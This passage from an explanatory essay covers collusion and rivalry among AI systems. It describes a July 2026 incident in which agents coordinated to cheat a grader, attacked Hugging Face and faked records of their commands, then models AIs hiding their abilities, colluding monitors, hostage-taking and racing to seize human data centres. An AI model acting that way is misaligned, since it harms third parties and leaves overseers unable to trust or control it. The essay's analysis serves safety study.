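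He also sees a problem for AI safety. Many researchers want AIs to be *corrigible*, meaning they let people shut them down or change them. A corrigible AI probably couldn't merge with one that refused human correction, because the merged AI would have to be either corrigible or not. If merging were a large advantage, corrigible AIs would fall behind, and their developers would be under pressure to give up the safeguard.

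Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in his newsletter essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can readily avoid collusion among superintelligent systems that only answer questions, and that such systems could then help with AI safety even if nobody trusted any one of them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he pictures advanced AI as a collection of services with limited jobs instead of a few agents with ambitions of their own.

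His argument depends on the AIs being different from one another. Suppose ten AIs each review a design for a hidden danger, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it instead of colluding to keep quiet. If they decide independently, there's about an 89% chance that at least one reports it. If they are copies that all make the same decision, the chance is only 20%. People could make collusion harder still by giving each system one narrow question, no memory of earlier work and no way to contact the others. A system that couldn't collect a reward later would have little to gain from a secret deal.

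Yudkowsky doesn't formally prove that superintelligences would cooperate. He accepts that some possible groups of them would betray one another, but doubts that this alone would help humans. Drexler's approach seems most promising when people design many systems and keep them apart. It seems much weaker when two systems interact freely, such as two AIs debating in front of a human judge. It doesn't apply to AIs that have already become independent powers with their own data centres, because nobody could assign them narrow roles.

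When two AIs are each tempted to report the other, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means both keeping quiet. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that people could discourage collusion by controlling how much AIs can learn about each other. But rival superintelligences would need that knowledge to make peace, so withholding it would make them less able to conspire against people but more likely to fight each other.

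### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of unplanned cooperation among AI agents happened in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AIs can exploit particular flaws in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that were stuck on them started looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered they could leave messages for one another, and one of them set up a shared message board.

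Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They were looking for a general way to fool the program they expected to mark their work. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for information there about how the marking worked. Of 533 agents active on the board around when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and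 unethical, but thought it would help the group.

More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. They developed rules for sharing files, claiming tasks and preventing interference with shared equipment. One agent became an important coordinator. It sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed some of these on. When METR looked at 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to the coordinator.

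Some agents also took risks for the group by volunteering for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. Several crashed or ended their own runs while producing information that helped others. Duclaux and colleagues call this behaviour apparently irrational for the individual agent. The agents may have sacrificed less than it seems, because recruiters looked for those with little of their working budget left and pressed others by pointing out that they had already lost their chance of a good score.

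Cooperation sometimes broke down when agents clashed over shared equipment or impersonated other agents. In response, agents adopted digital signatures, which they used on 429 messages. This is a small, real example of AIs inventing a way to verify one another, although the signatures could show who had sent a message but not whether it was true.

The agents also learned to make the record of their actions show one command when they had run another. METR found this in about 7% of the records, always in small tests that were easy to spot, but it can't rule out better-hidden cases. The agents did this to deceive an automated marker, but a rival AI that used the same kind of record to check a promise could be deceived in the same way.

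The agents' ability to work together did not stop them from sharing a mistake. Early on, they worked out how to produce answers that would have passed, but didn't use them because they wrongly believed that the marker would also check how they had got the answers. Hundreds of agents then spent days on increasingly ambitious ways around that check, which OpenAI hadn't switched on.

METR's account has limits. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the incident, to read most of them. The investigators found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where noted.

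### From teammates to rivals

The incident is good evidence that current agents can cooperate on a large scale without being asked. It therefore supports the worry about collusion, particularly among copies, since about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained its agents to work with other agents in some situations. They may therefore have treated requests on the board much like instructions.

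It is much weaker evidence about whether rivals would avoid fighting. The agents were all trying to fool the same marker, and they could all pass with the same trick because one agent's success took nothing away from another's. Rivals compete for things that only one of them can have. An AI that gets 60 of 100 data centres leaves only 40 for its opponent, and any information it shares might help that opponent defeat it later.

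A closer test would give agents from different developers conflicting goals, something valuable to divide and a chance to betray each other. Chupilkin's attack game comes nearer to this than the Hugging Face incident does. Exchanging messages made attacks less common in the game, but the agents could only tell each other what they meant to do. They could not read each other's code, bind themselves to a promise or build a successor, so the game does not test the methods that might distinguish superintelligences from human rivals.

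## What rivalry among AIs would mean for humans

People would be living among rival AIs whether the AIs fought or made peace. An AI that treated people badly might lose them to a rival, which gives people some protection they wouldn't have under a single ruler. But an AI with rivals might also need more resources to keep up, including some that people own.

### A ruler that people can leave

Thompson considers several equally strong AIs. Each can take what it likes from people in its own area but not from a rival. People are too weak to punish any of them, but they can move some of their production to another AI's area. Each year the local AI can plunder them or take a moderate share. If it ever plunders, some people leave for good.

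The formula for when restraint is better than plunder is the same as for a ruler whose people can't leave. The AI now gets little after plundering because people have left, rather than because they have lost their reason to work. If plunder yields 100 units in the first year and 5 a year afterwards, and restraint yields 60 a year, restraint is again better for the AI if its discount factor is above about 0.42.

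People's ability to leave also limits how much the AI can take. Suppose a rival would take only 20 units a year, and moving would be as bad for people as losing another 10. People will then leave if the local AI takes more than 30. This limit is better for people if the AI holds back, but it also makes plunder more tempting, raising the discount factor needed for restraint to about 0.74. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would show restraint if it could take 60 a year but would plunder if it could take only 30.

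Thompson accepts that competition stops protecting people if they can't move, if the AIs collude, or if one AI is much stronger than the rest. If all the AIs agreed to take 60, for example, people would pay to move and gain nothing. An AI might also close its borders, as East Germany did when it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. An AI that could seize everything people owned could probably also stop them from leaving. And people can't take farmland with them, so an AI that wanted only their land might prefer that they leave.

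Rivalry can also make an AI less patient. In Thompson's example, each AI is secure in its own area. If an AI with a discount factor of 0.8 instead had a 50% chance each year of losing its area to a rival, it would value the future as if its discount factor were 0.4. With the example's other figures unchanged, it would then plunder. Thompson suggests that if many AIs had weak claims to the same human goods, each might get only one chance to take them. People would then have to rely on producing little and demanding payment in advance.

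Rivals might also restrain one another directly. The blog post *A Dark Forest of ASIs* suggests that an AI might not try to dominate the world because other AIs could destroy it for trying. It might instead keep few resources and hide, like the civilisations in the *Three-Body Problem* novels. That would be good for people, but it requires AIs that can achieve their goals with few resources. Large data centres are also hard to hide, and an AI that depended on secrecy for its safety would have a reason to attack human investigators who came close to finding it.

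### What people's help is worth

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni asks how much people could gain if several AIs competed to work with them. He assumes that people can work with only one AI, and that the others get only what they can produce alone.

As before, an AI with an independence of 0.7 would give up at most 30% of the resources to keep people working. Two such AIs would outbid each other until they offered people the full 30%. This is six times the 5% that a dominant AI offered in the earlier example, and three times the 10% that people needed to be as well off as before AI.

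In general, competition can raise people's share to at most one minus the AIs' independence. At an independence of 0.95, the highest bid is 5%, half of what people need, and fully independent AIs would have no reason to bid. More bidders wouldn't raise this limit, because no AI would offer more for human help than it was worth.

Even this holds only if the AIs really compete. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or several AIs run by one developer, might bargain as a single party. People would also have to bargain as a single party to get the full benefit. If they undercut one another, like the ten towns that could all supply the same part, the AIs could pay them very little.

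### Which AIs would spread

Competition also affects which kinds of AI become common. Mohseni supposes that AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep. A considerate AI that leaves some for people would then grow more slowly than a ruthless one that leaves nothing, so ruthless AIs will spread unless something penalises them. The penalty could come from monitors who confiscate resources, developers who retire a model or customers who leave.

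Suppose monitors catch 40% of ruthless AIs and take half the resources of each one they catch. Ruthless AIs then keep 80% of their resources on average. Considerate AIs that leave people 10% keep 90%, so they grow faster than ruthless ones. If they leave people 30%, they keep only 70%, and ruthless AIs gradually displace them. Penalties must therefore be stricter if considerate AIs leave people a larger share.

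This displacement could be slow. If an AI that kept everything would double its resources each year, the considerate AIs in the second case would grow by 70% a year and the ruthless ones by 80%. Ruthless AIs that started with 1% of the resources would need about 80 years to reach half, which would give people time to respond if they noticed. Mohseni also simulated a path from AIs that mostly depend on people to AIs that don't need them at all. People's average welfare fell below its old level three quarters of the way along the path with a fixed mix of AIs, 68% of the way with slow selection, and 29% of the way with fast selection.

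The danger is greater if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, because ruthless monitors won't report other ruthless AIs. Suppose detection is 40% when every monitor is honest and falls in proportion as ruthless AIs replace honest ones. When half are ruthless, detection is 20% and the expected penalty is 0.1, which equals what considerate AIs lose by leaving people 10%. Half is therefore the tipping point, below which ruthless AIs die out and above which they take over. If considerate AIs left people 15%, the tipping point would fall to a quarter.

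Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the population they monitor. Humans would qualify, but they might not catch 40% of ruthless AIs far cleverer than themselves. He also shows that an AI may hide its abilities even if it means no harm, because it expects people to halt any AI that seems too capable. Monitors who caught an AI hiding its abilities would therefore still not know whether it was ruthless.

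AIs that care about people might also each rely on the others to support them. If one AI gives people food, every AI that wants them fed benefits, including those that gave nothing. If two AIs start with equal resources, and one grows by 8% a year because it supports people while the other grows by 10%, the generous AI has about 29% of their combined resources after 50 years. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources cares too little about people, their share eventually falls to what they need for their old standard of living, or lower.

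A considerate AI could try to avoid this by keeping everything until the competition ended and being generous afterwards, but people would then have to survive the competition without its help.

### Bystanders, hostages and proxies

A fight among AIs might hurt people even if none of the AIs meant to. An AI that cut a region's electricity to stop its rival's data centres would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps. Two AIs that relied on the same grid would both have a reason to spare it. If one of them built its own power stations, it would lose much less than its rival from an attack on the grid.

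People could also become hostages, and this danger is greatest if one of the AIs cares about them. Suppose that AI would give up as many as 20 data centres to prevent an epidemic, and its ruthless rival would have to give up the equivalent of one to start it. The rival could threaten to start the epidemic and demand almost 20 data centres. If the caring AI were known never to give in, the rival would gain nothing by threatening it. But if the rival had already bound itself to carry out the threat, as in a commitment race, refusing would lead to many deaths. A ruthless AI could also put its data centres in the middle of cities to make an opponent that cared about people hesitate to attack.

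AIs that wanted to avoid a direct war might use people as proxies. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union never openly fought each other, but they supported opposing sides in Korea and Vietnam, where millions of people died. Rival AIs could similarly back different governments or rebel groups, whose members might think the war was entirely their own.

Human factions might even seek this arrangement. As *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* points out, a faction that feared its opponents would use AI against it might try to win an AI's loyalty first, perhaps by offering it more computing power or protection from being shut down. An AI that had no reason to confront humanity as a whole might then gain a reason for conflict by taking a side.

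### A race to take what humans hold

An AI might also attack people because it was worried about another AI. Saklakov's *Formal Analysis* suggests that one of two misaligned AIs might confront humans first to get ahead of the other. The paper doesn't model this case, but a small example shows how it could happen.

Suppose two AIs have 30 data centres each and humans have 40. The AIs expect to fight each other later, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the data centres the two of them hold by then. If one AI seizes all the human data centres, it will have 70 to its rival's 30. If both try, each gets 20 of them. Taking them also harms an AI as much as a drop of 5 percentage points in its chance of winning would. The table shows each AI's chance of winning, minus 5 points if it takes human data centres.

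| | B leaves humans alone | B seizes human data centres |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves humans alone** | 50 each | A 30, B 65 |
| **A seizes human data centres** | A 65, B 30 | 45 each |

Each AI does better by seizing the data centres whatever the other does, so both seize them, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Humans lose all 40 even though neither AI is hostile to them. An AI without a rival wouldn't need to win a later war, so it wouldn't have this reason to seize the data centres.

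A rival can also make an AI attack before it is ready. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of seizing control from humans today, and the chance rises steadily to 90% over five years. Without a rival, a patient AI would wait. But if a rival has a 30% chance each year of taking control first, an AI that waits five years has only about a 15% chance of success, so attacking now is better. If the rival's yearly chance is only 10%, waiting gives the AI about a 53% chance and is still the better choice. A close race could therefore lead to an open conflict instead of a quiet takeover. Humans would have a good chance of winning that conflict, but it could still kill many people.

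An AI's rival might be its own replacement. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI that knows its developers are about to replace it with a new version might act against people without being sure its plan will work.

Competition could also put an AI that spared people at a disadvantage, so even one that wanted to spare them might decide against it. The month's delay that Paul Christiano expects from keeping the Earth habitable would hardly matter to a patient AI that ruled alone. But if AIs were doubling their abilities every four months, an AI that accepted the delay would be about 16% less capable than a rival that didn't. If they were doubling every week, it would have only about a twentieth of its rival's ability.

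If countries were racing to build superintelligence, a government afraid of falling behind would be less willing to stop an AI that showed signs of seeking more power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the United States could lose such a race or provoke a conflict that might turn nuclear, and that unless the superpowers work together, AI itself might win and all of humanity lose.

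Saklakov conjectures, but does not prove, that a single AI with a reason to seize power could draw all the others into a conflict, including those that would have preferred peace. But if the other AIs were strong enough to stop the first one quickly, its attempt might end before they had any reason to join in.

### Peace at human expense

Peace among the AIs could be bad for people, because the AIs might reach it by taking what people own. In an earlier example, two AIs went to war because each one's program demanded 55 of 100 data centres. If people owned another ten, the AIs could avoid war by taking those, which would give each AI its 55 and leave people with none.

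European powers that had often fought one another made a similar deal in Berlin in 1884 and 1885. They agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa and didn't invite any African rulers to take part.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs with different goals could conspire without discussing it, because each could work out what the others would do. In the post's analogy, two criminals tell the police that they were in a café together. If they know each other well enough, they will give matching answers about what they ate without having rehearsed them.

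This kind of cooperation seems easiest when there is one obvious thing to do, such as staying quiet about each other's lies. It would be harder for AIs to divide up the world's power stations without communicating, because they would all have to guess the same division. An AI might also do better by telling humans about the conspiracy, as long as humans could still reward that AI and punish the others.

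### Humans as allies

People could try to use the AIs' rivalry by rewarding any AI that exposed another's plans. They wouldn't have to trust the informer if they could check what it told them. If an AI reported that its rival had a secret data centre in a certain building, inspectors could go and look. But if it claimed that its rival would betray humans in ten years, people would have no way to tell an honest warning from a lie meant to remove a competitor.

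An open alliance with one AI would be riskier. While humans still ran the power stations and chip factories, an AI that was losing to its rival might agree to generous terms in return for their help. Once it had won, it would need them less, and they would have no rival to turn to. Bengio and colleagues argue that deals generally last when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict. By helping their ally win completely, humans would remove a reason for it to treat them well. They would then depend on whether it cared about them, as they would under any AI that ruled unopposed.

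Even a loyal AI ally might not be able to protect humans. Bengio and colleagues describe a hostile superintelligence that secretly prepares a contagious, lethal virus. A friendly superintelligence might design a vaccine quickly, but testing and manufacturing it could still take months or years, and the attacker could release more viruses in the meantime. More AIs would also mean more possible attackers. If each of ten AIs independently had a 2% chance of launching such an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 18%. Stockpiles of protective equipment and spare vaccine factories would help, but they would need to be ready before the attack.

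Humans could maintain a balance of power by always supporting the weaker AI instead of choosing a permanent ally. Britain often tried to do this among the powers of continental Europe, but it had a strong navy and the sea to protect it. Humans would have no such barrier against AIs. They would also have to agree on when to change sides, and the policy would work only by prolonging the rivalry and its dangers.

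Humans might not be able to hold the balance of power between rival AIs for long either. Suppose two AIs each control about 45% of the world's computing power and humans control the other 10%. If one AI's lead over the other is usually about 3% of the total, humans can cancel it by supporting the weaker side. But if the AIs double their computing power every year and humans don't add to theirs, the human share will fall below 3% in less than two years, and to about 0.35% in five. If humans could slow the doubling to once every four years by controlling the supply of chips, they could hold the balance for about seven years.
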